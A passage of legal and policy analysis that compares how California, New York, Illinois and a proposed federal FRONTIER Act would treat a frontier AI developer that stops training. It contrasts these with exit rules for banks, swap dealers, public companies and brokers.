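The comparison assumes that Congress enacts the FRONTIER Act on 1 January 2027, so its framework, audit and disclosure duties begin a year later. That date is unrealistically early. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pushing for a September committee session on the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

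Firm F would probably not face the federal and state duties together. The bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits or incident reports. Because of the word "new", it is somewhat unclear whether the bill would also block existing state laws. For this purpose, a developer includes anyone who "owns" a model, so states could not impose these duties on a company that bought Firm F's weights, even though that company would not be a frontier developer under the bill.

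The Illinois column assumes that "trains" covers a company that has finished training.

| Date | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027: model on sale | framework, quarterly summaries, incident reports | same, plus disclosure statement | disclosure statement, quarterly summaries, incident reports | transparency report for any new or modified deployment |
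| 1 January 2028: model still on sale | incident reports | incident reports | incident reports | framework, audit, disclosure statement, quarterly summaries, incident reports |
| 1 July 2028: weights in storage | incident reports | probably nothing | incident reports | framework, audit, quarterly summaries, incident reports |
| 1 April 2029: below the federal large tier | incident reports | probably nothing | incident reports | incident reports; perhaps keeping old audit reports |

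Illinois never requires Firm F to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even though the firm was large and selling the model throughout 2027. Those duties take effect on 1 January 2028, the same day the firm stops being large because its 2027 revenue was only $400 million. If that revenue had been $501 million, it would have owed both for 2028.

The delay in Illinois probably gives auditors time to set up. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 postponed its audits until 2030 for that reason, according to a State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law doesn't require audits. With a start date three years away, Firm F would have avoided the audits by an even wider margin.

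Under the federal bill, Firm F's past spending would still make it large on 1 January 2028, so it would have to hire an auditor by that date and again by 1 January 2029, six months after the weights went into storage. If Congress passed the bill a year later than assumed, Firm F would owe only one audit. If Congress passed it on or after 1 April 2028, Firm F would leave the large tier before the first audit was due.

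The second audit would cover a company with no customers and no models in development. An auditor could still usefully check who can access the weights, whether the company tests its security, and whether anyone would notice a theft. The case for this audit depends on how dangerous the model still is, which the 36-month spending total does not measure.

After closing the service, the firm also no longer needs a federal disclosure statement, because a large developer needs one only to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. From July 2028 to March 2029, Firm F would owe audits but would not have to keep its contact details current with the government. This looks like an oversight, and adding "store" to the list would fix it.

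The bill's definition of a foundation model creates a more serious problem for stored models. A foundation model must be "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce, and a frontier model must be a foundation model. Firm F could argue that its model stopped meeting that definition when the service closed, so the remaining duties no longer apply. The government could answer that a model once made available still meets the definition, and that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes storage. The government's reading is better, because otherwise Firm F would not have to report the theft of weights that had been on sale the previous month. Congress could remove Firm F's argument by adding "or stored" to the definition of a foundation model.

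### Duties that carry no penalty

After 1 January 2028, Firm F still has to report incidents in New York, but the act's main penalty clause no longer covers it. That clause lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation by "a large frontier developer" and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and making a misleading statement. The clause does not mention ordinary frontier developers, although they have some of the same duties.

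California's law has the same gap because its penalty clause, which sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, also names only large frontier developers. Illinois copied the limitation, using New York's amounts and adding missed audits to the list of breaches. The gap extends beyond companies that have stopped training to active laboratories that train frontier models but have no revenue.

The history of SB 53 suggests how its penalty clause came to cover only large developers. An earlier draft, which would have required audits from 2030, defined catastrophic risk by reference to a "large developer". According to a later California State Assembly analysis, amendments in September 2025 limited frameworks to large developers, gave smaller frontier developers a lighter transparency report and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The drafters may have overlooked the penalty clause when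 they extended some duties to smaller companies, or they may have left those companies out on purpose, since the legislature wanted to avoid burdening them. New York and Illinois followed California's template, and neither state's act gives a reason for the choice.

The gap should not erase penalties for earlier breaches. If Firm F failed to publish its framework in 2027, it should still be liable in 2028, because it was a large frontier developer when it broke the law. The case is harder when a duty arises in one year and the deadline falls in the next. Suppose Firm F discovered a reportable incident on 20 December 2027. California's deadline would fall on 4 January 2028, three days after Firm F stopped being large. Firm F could ignore the deadline and argue that it was no longer a large developer when the report was due.

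Other laws may fill part of the gap. California's Unfair Competition Law lets public prosecutors seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. That is much less than the $1 million that a large developer risks. New York's attorney general can sue over repeated or persistent illegality in running a business, but one unreported incident might not qualify. California's whistleblower rules provide stronger remedies. A covered employee can sue a frontier developer of any size, ask for an injunction and recover attorney's fees.

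The disclosure penalties in New York and Illinois do not help much either, because a company that has dropped below the revenue threshold no longer has to file disclosures.

The FRONTIER Act closes the gap by making every frontier developer liable for up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Suppose Firm F discovered in May 2029 that its weights had been stolen, and it reported the theft 30 days late. It could owe up to $30 million, despite having had no revenue for almost a year. California's act would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury, and its penalty clause would not apply to Firm F even then.

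Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes cosponsor Scott Franklin: "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The bill applies that principle to duties but not to this penalty, which has the same maximum in every tier. Because the penalty is "not more than" that maximum, a court could fine a company in Firm F's position far less, but the bill lists no factors for choosing the amount. A lower maximum for ordinary frontier developers would still give them a reason to report thefts, without threatening a dormant company with a fine it could never pay.

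The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a frontier developer of any size. An order could suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. It would bind the developer's affiliates, successors and assigns, which could probably include a buyer of the model's weights. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to prison.

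These orders, the bill's strongest remedy, would have limited use against a company that only stores its model weights. The Secretary could stop Firm F from reopening its service, but storage is not among the activities an order can restrict, even though the bill recognizes it as a source of catastrophic risk. If the government learned that a criminal group was about to break into Firm F's servers, this section would not clearly let it order Firm F to improve security or delete the weights. The government would have to rely on cooperation or on powers in other laws.

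### The "plus 5 years" rule

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to keep an unredacted copy of each audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, "plus 5 years". The formula comes from SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to keep their safety protocols and audit reports while a model was available for commercial or public use and for five years afterward. New York's first version of the RAISE Act applied a similar period to safety protocols, but the March 2026 amendment removed it.

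Firm F's deployment ends on 30 June 2028, so under the federal bill it would keep its audit reports for five years, until 30 June 2033. This gives investigators time to find out what the company knew if someone misuses the model after the service closes. The period is less suitable for audits done long after deployment ends. A company that stayed large because of unrelated AI spending might receive an audit report in 2034 on a model it had withdrawn in 2028, after the five years had already passed.

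It is unclear whether Firm F would have to keep its audit reports for the full five years. The federal duty falls on "a large frontier developer", and Firm F leaves that tier on 1 April 2029. On a literal reading, it could destroy the reports that day. The better reading is that a company takes on the duty when it receives a report and remains bound by it after its size changes, since the five-year requirement would otherwise not cover many of the companies that most need it. The Illinois wording supports this reading slightly more strongly because it refers to "the large frontier developer", which points back to the company that hired the auditor.

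It is also unclear which model has to remain deployed. The Illinois text refers to "a frontier model", which read literally could mean any developer's, while the federal bill specifies a model "of such developer". Neither text links the report to the models the auditor examined, so a company that always has at least one frontier model on sale might have to keep every audit report it has ever received.

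Published weights make the end date much harder to find. Suppose Firm F put its weights on a public download site in June 2028 and removed them a year later, after thousands of people had made copies. Both texts define deploying as making a model available to a third party, so there are at least three possible dates for the start of the five years:

- June 2028, if deployment is a single act that Firm F completed by publishing the file.
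- June 2029, if deployment lasts as long as Firm F itself offers the file.
- No date in the foreseeable future, if the model remains deployed while anyone else offers a copy.

June 2029 is the most sensible answer. The phrase "for as long as" implies that deployment lasts for some time, which counts against June 2028. Waiting for every copy to disappear would make the period depend on strangers and probably make the duty permanent. But the texts don't specify who must deploy the model, only that it "is deployed", so a regulator could argue for the longest period. Keeping a few documents costs little, so a careful company would keep them. The uncertainty matters more to a liquidator who wants to close the company and needs to know when to discard its files.

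Other retention rules avoid this problem by counting from a fixed event. The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers to keep assessments by licensed outside verifiers for at least five years after each assessment is complete. The verifier must also keep a copy, so one can remain if the developer no longer exists. For redacted information, the bill sets a five-year retention period that starts on the date of publication. The state laws also require developers to keep redacted information for five years without giving a starting date, though publication is the obvious one.

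For audit reports, neither a period that starts when the report is completed nor one that starts when the company stops offering the model is clearly better. Five years from completion is easy to calculate, but a company could discard a 2028 report in 2033 while customers were still using the model. The law could require companies to keep each report until five years after the later of the two dates. That would set a clear end date for keeping reports on models with published weights and cover audits done after a model is withdrawn.

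### A pause in training

A temporary halt barely changes a company's status. For example, a large frontier developer would keep almost the same status if it delayed training its next model for six weeks to improve its security but continued its smaller research projects.

A six-week delay in training does not affect a company's status under a definition that uses the words "has trained", because its earlier training runs still count. Illinois uses a present-tense verb, but this makes little difference because a company that plans to resume in six weeks is still in the business of training models. The delay also does not reduce the previous year's revenue. Even if a company with steady spending stopped all AI spending for six weeks, its 36-month total would fall by only about 4 percent.

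If the company also withholds new frontier models, it has fewer deployments to report. The calendar duties continue, and the summaries of internal-use risk may be more informative than usual, because a company can learn a lot from a powerful unreleased model.

Keeping the duties in force during a pause makes sense because the older models are still in use and a company could otherwise time a short halt to avoid an audit. The drawback is that a company gets no relief for slowing down voluntarily, though much relief would be hard to justify for a six-week delay.

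If Firm F had called its stop on 31 December 2026 a pause, its position would have been the same in California, in New York and under the FRONTIER Act. In Illinois, calling it a pause would have weakened the firm's best argument, which depends on having left the business for good. Because there is no official way to declare a stop permanent, Firm F would have to prove that its stop was permanent through its conduct, such as by selling its training chips, ending its computing contracts and dismissing the engineers who ran the training.

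## What compliance costs, and a US proposal with a fixed tail

In September 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule under which a company that had stopped training large models would have sent the government a statement of no activity every three months. It could have stopped reporting after the seventh statement. The rule never took effect, but it is a useful comparison because it fixed the length of this reporting tail in advance and came with an official estimate of the work involved.

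### The reporting rule of 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intention to develop, the most powerful AI models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024, then proposed regular reporting in a Federal Register notice (2024).

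A company would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have had to report acquiring or building a closely connected computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which could in theory complete such a run in under 12 days. Both requirements would also have covered activities planned for the next six months, so a run due to start on 1 March 2026 would have appeared in the filing of 15 October 2025 if the company had planned it by then.

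A company would have filed by email. The bureau would then have sent it questions about the training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and safety test results, and given it 30 days to answer. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) puts the maximum penalty for not reporting at $10,000 or a year in prison.

### Seven statements of no activity

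If the rule had been in force, Firm F's filings around the end of its training would probably have looked like this:

| Due date | Quarter covered | Filing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2026 | July to September 2026 | notification that training is under way |
| 15 January 2027 | October to December 2026 | notification of the last training |
| 15 April 2027 | January to March 2027 | first statement of no activity |
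| Every three months until 15 July 2028 | April 2027 to June 2028 | second to sixth statements |
| 15 October 2028 | July to September 2028 | seventh and last statement |

The last statement is due about 21 months after Firm F stops training and three and a half months after it closes its service. Firm F would then have owed nothing more under the rule unless it planned another large run or large cluster. The bureau did not explain why it chose seven statements, but with the final notification they make up two years of quarterly filings.

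The notice was inconsistent about the period each report would cover. According to its introduction, reports would cover the past quarter as well as future plans, but the proposed regulation would have required companies to list activities planned for the six months after the filing. Under the regulation's wording, Firm F would have had nothing to list on 15 January 2027. That filing would have been its first statement of no activity, and the last would have been due on 15 July 2028.

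The notice's more important inconsistency was about what the statements should cover. The proposed regulation would have required a company to confirm only that it had no large training run or new cluster to report. The introduction's version would have required it to confirm that nothing had changed since its last report, including who held the weights and how the company protected them. If Firm F had sold its weights in 2027, or dismissed the staff who guarded them, it would have had to report this only under the introduction's version.

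The seven statements had to be consecutive, so a company that trained a model above the threshold every 18 months would never have finished them. *Commerce prepares for an AI warfare future with quarterly reports*, a memo by the law firm Winston & Strawn on Mondaq, points out that a single report would have committed a company to seven statements. A plan alone could trigger the requirement, so a company that reported a planned run and canceled it a week later would still have spent almost two years filing statements.

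The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes this as his first AI-related action after returning to office. The revocation removed the instruction the rule was meant to carry out, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version.

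### The estimate of 5,000 hours

The bureau estimated that the rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. If 15 companies had shared the work equally, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. With five companies, each would have spent 1,000 hours.

The notice does not explain how the bureau reached its estimate of 5,000 hours or convert the hours into dollars. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total is $1 million, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. Even if the bureau's estimate was several times too low, that is a trivial sum for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

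Most of those hours would presumably have gone into answering the bureau's questions, which a company with no activity would not have received. The bureau gave no separate estimate for the statements of no activity. Even if a lawyer had spent ten hours checking each statement, the seven statements would have taken 70 hours and cost $14,000 at the same rate.

### What the state laws cost

The official figures for California's law cover the government's costs, not companies' costs. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill in its final form, reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million in each later year. That would pay for eight staff, including lawyers and analysts, plus outside consultants.

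The estimate probably relates to an earlier version of the bill. It includes the cost of setting up a system for incident reports, but the final text gives that job to the Office of Emergency Services, for which the analysis has no figure. The estimate also includes $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster, which is unrelated to supervising developers. California expects to pay these costs mainly from its general budget.

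New York and Illinois instead charge the cost of administration to large frontier developers. Each developer pays a "pro rata" share, but neither the New York State Senate's text nor the Illinois act sets an amount or specifies what the shares are proportional to. The basis used could greatly change what a company of Firm F's size pays. Suppose a state spends $2 million a year on administration and there are ten large frontier developers, including Firm F. With equal shares, each would pay $200,000. If shares were proportional to revenue, and the ten developers and their affiliates together took in $1 trillion, Firm F would pay $1,600 on its $800 million.

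New York's first charges may be low because its oversight office is still small. But the state can also bill for indirect costs, which could include part of the wider department's overhead.

Illinois can also charge for past deficits, which favors companies that drop out of coverage. If the state's emergency management agency spends more in 2027 than it estimated, it can recover the shortfall in 2028 from the companies that are large by then. Firm F will have dropped below the revenue threshold, so it will pay none of the shortfall, but a company that becomes large on 1 January 2028 will help pay for a year in which it was not covered.

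In both states, the charge normally ends when a company stops being large. But if the supermarket group bought Firm F, the group's revenue would keep Firm F large. The Illinois General Assembly's fee clause applies to "each large frontier developer", whether or not it still develops, deploys or operates a model. If "trains" covers a company that has finished training, Firm F could owe a yearly fee for a model in storage, even though it would no longer have to file a disclosure statement.

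The fee also makes it more expensive for Firm F to file in Illinois as a precaution in 2027. Fees are generally nonrefundable, so Firm F might not get its money back if a court later held that the act had never applied to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the wider problem that companies may do more than the law requires, out of caution, when a definition is unclear. Firm F should probably still file, because a year of penalties at $1,000 a day would come to $365,000, on top of the unpaid fee.

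### The price of an audit

An audit could easily cost more than all of a dormant company's other paperwork. Under the Illinois act, the developer and the auditor agree on the price, which cannot depend on the result. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, have access to unredacted documents and write a detailed report. As an illustration, four people working on this for six weeks at $400 an hour would cost $384,000. The first audits under the act are not due until 2028.

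An audit of a single stored model should be cheaper because there are no new releases to examine. Some work would stay the same, such as checking the auditor's independence, agreeing on security rules for the visit and writing the report. Under the FRONTIER Act, Firm F's second audit would come when the firm had no customers to help pay for it.

One audit may eventually meet more than one government's requirements. If federal rules on incident reporting and audits are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own, the state must designate them. A developer that declares it will follow a designated rule counts as complying with the state act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The 2024 Commerce proposal would not have qualified, because it required neither incident reports nor independent audits.

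New York allows a similar substitution, but only for incident reporting. Companies can reuse much of the same framework in several states, but doing so doesn't reduce the yearly charges, because New York and Illinois each recover their own administrative costs.

### European estimates

The early cost estimates for the EU's AI Act are of little use for companies like Firm F. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the think tank CEPS and its partners estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000 a year for a high-risk AI system that had cost €170,000 to build. They multiplied the estimated staff time for each task by a standard wage. But the Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so the study did not cover the duties that now apply to Firm F. Scaling the estimate up with development cost would also be misleading, because a model that costs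 a thousand times more to train does not take a thousand times longer to write a report on.

### Which costs remain after training

When a company stops training, it no longer has to test new models or write transparency reports for them. These are probably among an active developer's most expensive duties, because they need skilled staff and a lot of computing. The remaining costs are mostly fixed, so they take a growing share of a shrinking company's income. A company that is still large pays the yearly charges in New York and Illinois, reviews its framework and, from 2028, hires an auditor under Illinois law.

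The state laws cost a company very little once it is no longer large. It needs someone who can recognize and report an incident, and it may have to keep records. Securing its model weights properly could cost far more, but the state laws do not directly require a smaller developer to do so. A dormant company with low compliance costs may therefore be spending too little on security.

### The dispute over inactive companies

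A company that has stopped developing models could argue that most of these duties no longer make anyone safer. Reviewing a risk framework every year is useful while a company keeps producing new models, but the tenth review of one unchanged model is unlikely to find much. Scott Franklin's argument for the FRONTIER Act, that it should spare smaller innovators from red tape, could also apply to a formerly large company that no longer develops anything.

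Supporters of regulation can answer that a model in use or in storage still poses a risk. They also argue that compliance takes little extra work. The California Senate Rules Committee quotes a coalition led by the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, which called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This is a good argument about an active laboratory with its own safety team, but it is much weaker for a company that has dismissed that team, because the law then requires work that nobody there would otherwise do.

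Continuing duties probably do little to discourage companies from leaving the field, though companies might argue otherwise. A company that keeps training usually owes the same duties and more, so leaving still reduces its costs, just by less than if the duties ended at once. The effect on new companies could be greater, since a company considering its first large run would have to budget for the years afterward. With a tail like the Commerce proposal's, that cost would be negligible beside the cost of the run. Several years of audits could cost $1 million or more, which might matter to a small company but would rarely decide whether it trained a frontier model.

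The stronger objection to a statement of no activity is that it may reveal too little. Under the proposed regulation, the government would have learned from the statement that Firm F had not resumed training, but not whether Firm F still had the weights or had secured them. Adding those two facts would take perhaps a few more hours each time if the company already tracked them. If it did not, finding out would take more work, but the government would have good reason to want the answer.

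Even if a statement costs little to prepare, someone has to send it. A bankrupt company may have no employees left by the time the third or fourth statement is due, and a liquidator will want to close its affairs as soon as possible. The Commerce proposal defined "company" to include a legal successor, but it placed the filing duty on a "covered U.S. person", a separate term whose definition did not mention successors. If Firm F had dissolved in 2027 and sold its weights, the remaining statements might have stopped when the government most wanted to know who had the model.

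## How banks, swap dealers, listed companies and online platforms enter and leave regulation

Financial regulators have decades of experience with firms that grow, shrink and leave the business. Their rules usually specify how a firm enters and leaves regulation, as do the EU's rules for online platforms. The rules differ in what they measure, over what period, and whether a regulator has to approve the exit.

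### Swap dealers

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments calculated on a notional amount, a sum that usually does not change hands. On a $100 million interest-rate swap, for example, one side might pay a fixed 4 percent a year and the other a rate that moves with the market. Firms that deal in swaps in the United States must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) unless they do only a small amount of dealing.

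Under the CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018), a firm is not a swap dealer if the swaps it and its affiliates entered into as dealers over the preceding 12 months total no more than $8 billion in notional amount. The commission had originally chosen a limit of $3 billion, with a higher limit for a phase-in period, according to its *Order Establishing a New De Minimis Threshold Phase-In Termination Date*. The 2018 rule made the higher limit permanent.

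The window counts only new contracts. A ten-year swap drops out of the total after one year, although the dealer still has nine years of payments to make. A firm that dealt $4 billion a month and then stopped would have a total of $8 billion after ten months, which no longer exceeds the limit. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month spending total would shrink in the same way.

A registered dealer whose total falls below the limit has to apply to withdraw its registration. If it wants to keep dealing below the limit, it must have been registered for at least 12 months. This minimum stops a firm from registering for one busy quarter and leaving right afterward.

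Dealers must also keep records of each swap until five years after it ends, so the duty covers old contracts that the look-back window leaves out. Because the period runs separately for each swap, the rule avoids the uncertainty in Illinois's AI law over which model must remain deployed.

### Large banks

The Federal Reserve sorts large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) into four categories. The higher categories have stricter rules on capital, liquidity and stress tests. Under the eCFR's *Categorization of banking organizations* (the government's online text, as of July 2026), a company enters the lowest, Category IV, when its average total assets reach $100 billion. The average normally covers the four most recent calendar quarters, according to the definitions in Lexaris' *12 CFR Part 252*. To leave, the company must have had less than $100 billion in total assets in each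 of the four most recent quarters.

Suppose a company reports assets of $97 billion, $99 billion, $103 billion and $105 billion in successive quarters. The average is $101 billion, so it enters Category IV. The next year it reports $99 billion, $98 billion, $101 billion and $98 billion. The average is now $99 billion, but the company stays in Category IV because one quarter was above $100 billion. It needs three more quarters below $100 billion to leave.

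Category III is easier to enter than to leave. A company with at least $100 billion in assets can enter it by reaching $250 billion in total assets, or $75 billion in any of three risk measures, such as short-term borrowing from financial markets. To leave, it must stay below all four thresholds in each of four quarters, or keep its total assets below $100 billion for the same period. A company that entered because of its short-term borrowing could therefore repay all of it and still remain in Category III if another measure had reached its threshold.

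A company that moves between categories has until the first day of the second quarter after the change to meet its new requirements. According to the eCFR, a company must have a risk committee and test its liquidity until its assets have been below $100 billion for four consecutive quarters.

The Federal Reserve's dollar thresholds for banks may soon rise. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve planned to let banks grow larger before tougher standards applied. By 1 December, the Federal Reserve was still developing a proposal to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds through a five-year indexing mechanism, according to *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that fixed thresholds become more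 burdensome as prices rise and the economy grows, even if a bank's relative size and risk stay the same.

Indexing would also make it easier to leave. If the plan covered the $100 billion threshold and the index rose 3 percent a year, the threshold would be about $116 billion after five years. A company whose assets had stayed at $110 billion could then leave Category IV without shrinking.

### Large accelerated filers

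Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The largest, called large accelerated filers, must file their annual report within 60 days of the end of the financial year and have an outside auditor report on their internal financial controls. The SEC measures size by public float, the market value of the shares that insiders do not hold. It has long reasoned that companies with a large float are followed more closely by investors and can better afford detailed disclosure, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*.

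A company enters this status with a float of at least $700 million and normally leaves when the float falls below $560 million. The float is measured once a year, on the last business day of the company's second financial quarter, and the result affects the company's status from the end of that financial year. Without the gap between the two thresholds, a brief change in the share price could move a company in or out.

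Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* (2026) describes the SEC's proposal of 19 May 2026 to replace the five existing filer statuses with two main ones. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* reports that the threshold for large accelerated filers would rise to $2 billion and that a company would have to meet it two years in a row. The float would be based on the average share price over ten trading days instead of a single day's price. The two-year condition is meant to reduce frequent changes of status, as is the current gap between the entry and exit thresholds. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late October, so the $700 million threshold still applied.

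Georgiev (2026), a law professor who commented on the proposal, supports a simpler system but objects to how many companies would get lighter treatment. By default, about 81 percent of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis would face reduced disclosure requirements and need no auditor's report on their controls. He points out that Congress made the lighter regime for newly public companies temporary and set conditions for when it ends. Under the proposal, a company that stayed below the new threshold could keep the lighter duties permanently.

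### When a company stops reporting to investors

A company that drops out of the large tier still has the ordinary reporting duties. US securities law imposes these duties in more than one way, so how a company can end them depends on why it owes them.

A company must register its shares if it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors (mainly wealthy people and institutions). Under SEC Rule 12g-4, it can end that registration by certifying that it has fewer than 300 holders of record, or fewer than 500 if its assets were $10 million or less at the end of each of its last three financial years. The company can stop filing regular reports as soon as it files the certificate, and its registration normally ends 90 days later. If the SEC rejects the certificate, the company has 60 days to file the reports it missed. A company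 listed on a stock exchange must leave the exchange first.

The exit threshold of 300 holders is far below the entry threshold of 2,000. Two companies with 1,000 holders each could therefore owe different duties, because only one of them had 2,000 in the past.

Section 15(d) of the Securities Exchange Act separately requires reports from a company that has sold securities to the public under a registration statement. This duty never formally ends, but the law suspends it for any financial year that starts with fewer than 300 holders of record, except the year in which the registration statement took effect. If a company has 280 holders at the start of 2027 and 310 at the start of 2029, the duty returns for 2029. The duty therefore depends on a past sale, much as California's AI law relies on past training, but a company can go without filing for as long as its count at the start of each year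 stays below 300.

The number of holders of record is easy to verify from the shareholder register, but it is a weak measure of how many people have money invested in a company. A broker that holds shares for 5,000 customers generally counts as one holder, so a company with thousands of investors can have fewer than 300 holders of record and stop reporting. A company slightly above the limit can also get below it by buying out its smallest shareholders.

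### The "Hotel California" provision

Congress took a much stricter approach to some of the banks that received public money in the 2008 financial crisis. The investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies during the crisis, which put them under Federal Reserve supervision. They and many other companies then sold shares to the government through the bailout's Capital Purchase Program. Without a special rule, a company could have taken the money, recovered, given up its bank and left that supervision.

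Section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 stops some companies from leaving supervision this way. Lawyers call it the "Hotel California" provision (A&O Shearman, *US FSOC Announces Proposed Decision to Not Apply Hotel California Provision*), after the Eagles song about a hotel that guests can never leave. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, it applies to any company that was a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets on 1 January 2010 and had received assistance under the bailout program or taken part in it, and to any successor. If such a company stops being a bank holding company, the Federal Reserve continues to supervise it as a financial company whose failure could threaten the financial system.

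Both conditions are past facts, so a company cannot escape by shrinking or repaying the money. It can leave only by appealing to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. At least two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree to grant the appeal. If the Council refuses, it must reconsider at least once a year, according to FindLaw's *Treatment of certain companies that cease to be bank holding companies*.

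### How Zions got out

Zions Bancorporation, a regional banking company in Salt Lake City, had about $51 billion in assets on 1 January 2010, barely enough for section 117 to apply. It had sold the government $1.4 billion of preferred shares in 2008. It bought them all back in 2012, after paying $253 million in dividends on them, and in December 2012 the Treasury received $7.8 million for its remaining rights to buy Zions shares. Zions then had no bailout money left, but section 117 still applied to it.

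A separate part of Dodd-Frank also set stricter standards for large bank holding companies, at first those with at least $50 billion in assets. Harris Simmons, the chief executive of Zions, told Congress in 2015 that crossing this threshold had cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars for technology and outside services, and that it had hired nearly 500 compliance, risk and audit staff. Some banks of similar size were not subject to these standards because they had no holding company.

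In April 2018, Zions agreed to merge its holding company into its bank, which already held 99.7 percent of the group's assets. The next month, Congress raised the general threshold for the stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, while letting the Federal Reserve apply them from $100 billion. With $66 billion in assets, Zions would have been free of those standards if it had kept its holding company. But Congress did not change section 117. Morgan Lewis' *Thanks to Dodd-Frank* (2018) explains that the merger would therefore have brought Zions back under the stricter standards unless the Council granted its appeal.

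The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2018) first decided that section 117 covered the bank that would survive the merger. That bank had never been a bank holding company, so it could have argued that it would never "cease" to be one. The Council treated it as a successor, because otherwise any company could escape section 117 by merging into its own bank. The Council also agreed to rule before the merger, so that Zions would not have to complete an expensive reorganization without knowing whether it would achieve anything. It was willing to do so because Zions had a binding agreement and had already applied to its bank regulators, and it warned that it might refuse to consider a speculative plan.

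The Council then considered whether serious financial trouble at Zions could threaten the stability of the US financial system. It examined three ways in which the damage might spread:

- Losses to lenders and depositors would be limited. Zions had about $4 billion of debt, it had no large financial institutions among its depositors, and deposit insurance would protect many of the others.
- A forced sale of its assets would have little effect on other firms. In one model of such sales, Zions ranked 44th or 47th among financial institutions, depending on the type of shock.
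- Customers could find other banks. Zions had a large share of deposits in some states, but not of any market important enough to disrupt the wider system.

Zions scored 4 on a broader measure of systemic importance, the lowest of the 40 institutions that reported the data, compared with 467 for JPMorgan Chase. It had no foreign operations, and if it failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation could deal with it as a single bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks and had ten examiners assigned to Zions, would continue to supervise it full-time after the merger.

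The Council granted the appeal on 12 September 2018, provided the merger took place within 90 days. Zions completed the merger at the end of that month. Zions was the first bank to lose the label at the Council's discretion, according to American Banker's *FSOC removes Zions' systemic risk label*.

The decision is a good example of an exit based on present risk, but Zions was an easy case because it was the least important institution on the list and most of its supervision would continue. The decision gives little guidance on how the Council would treat a company in the middle of the ranking, or one that no other agency would inspect after its release. The Council must reconsider a refusal every year, but section 117 has no procedure for reconsidering a release if the company later grows. The Council would probably have to use its general power to designate risky financial companies.

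### Brokers who have left the industry

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision, has narrower authority over people who leave. Its *Retention of Jurisdiction* by-law lets it file a disciplinary complaint against a former broker for two years after the broker's registration ends. The complaint must concern conduct that began before the broker left, or a failure to provide information that FINRA requested during the two years. A 1992 amendment extended the period to two years and clarified that former brokers must supply information during that time.

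Without this rule, a broker under suspicion could escape a FINRA investigation by resigning before it finished. Most of an active broker's duties do end when the broker leaves, since someone who no longer advises clients doesn't need continuing training or supervision.

When a broker leaves, the firm must file a notice explaining why. If the firm amends that notice within two years to disclose possible misconduct, FINRA's two-year period for filing a complaint starts again. Suppose a broker leaves on 1 March 2026 and the firm files such an amendment on 1 February 2028. FINRA then has until 1 February 2030 to file a complaint, almost four years after the broker left. JD Supra's *Does FINRA Have Jurisdiction Over Me* points out that the complaint could concern unrelated conduct that FINRA already knew about.

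The restart makes sense when a firm discovers a fraud late, but it is harder to justify for an old matter that FINRA already had two years to pursue. FINRA has the same two years to pursue brokerage firms that resign or lose their membership, but no restart rule applies to them.

### Very large online platforms

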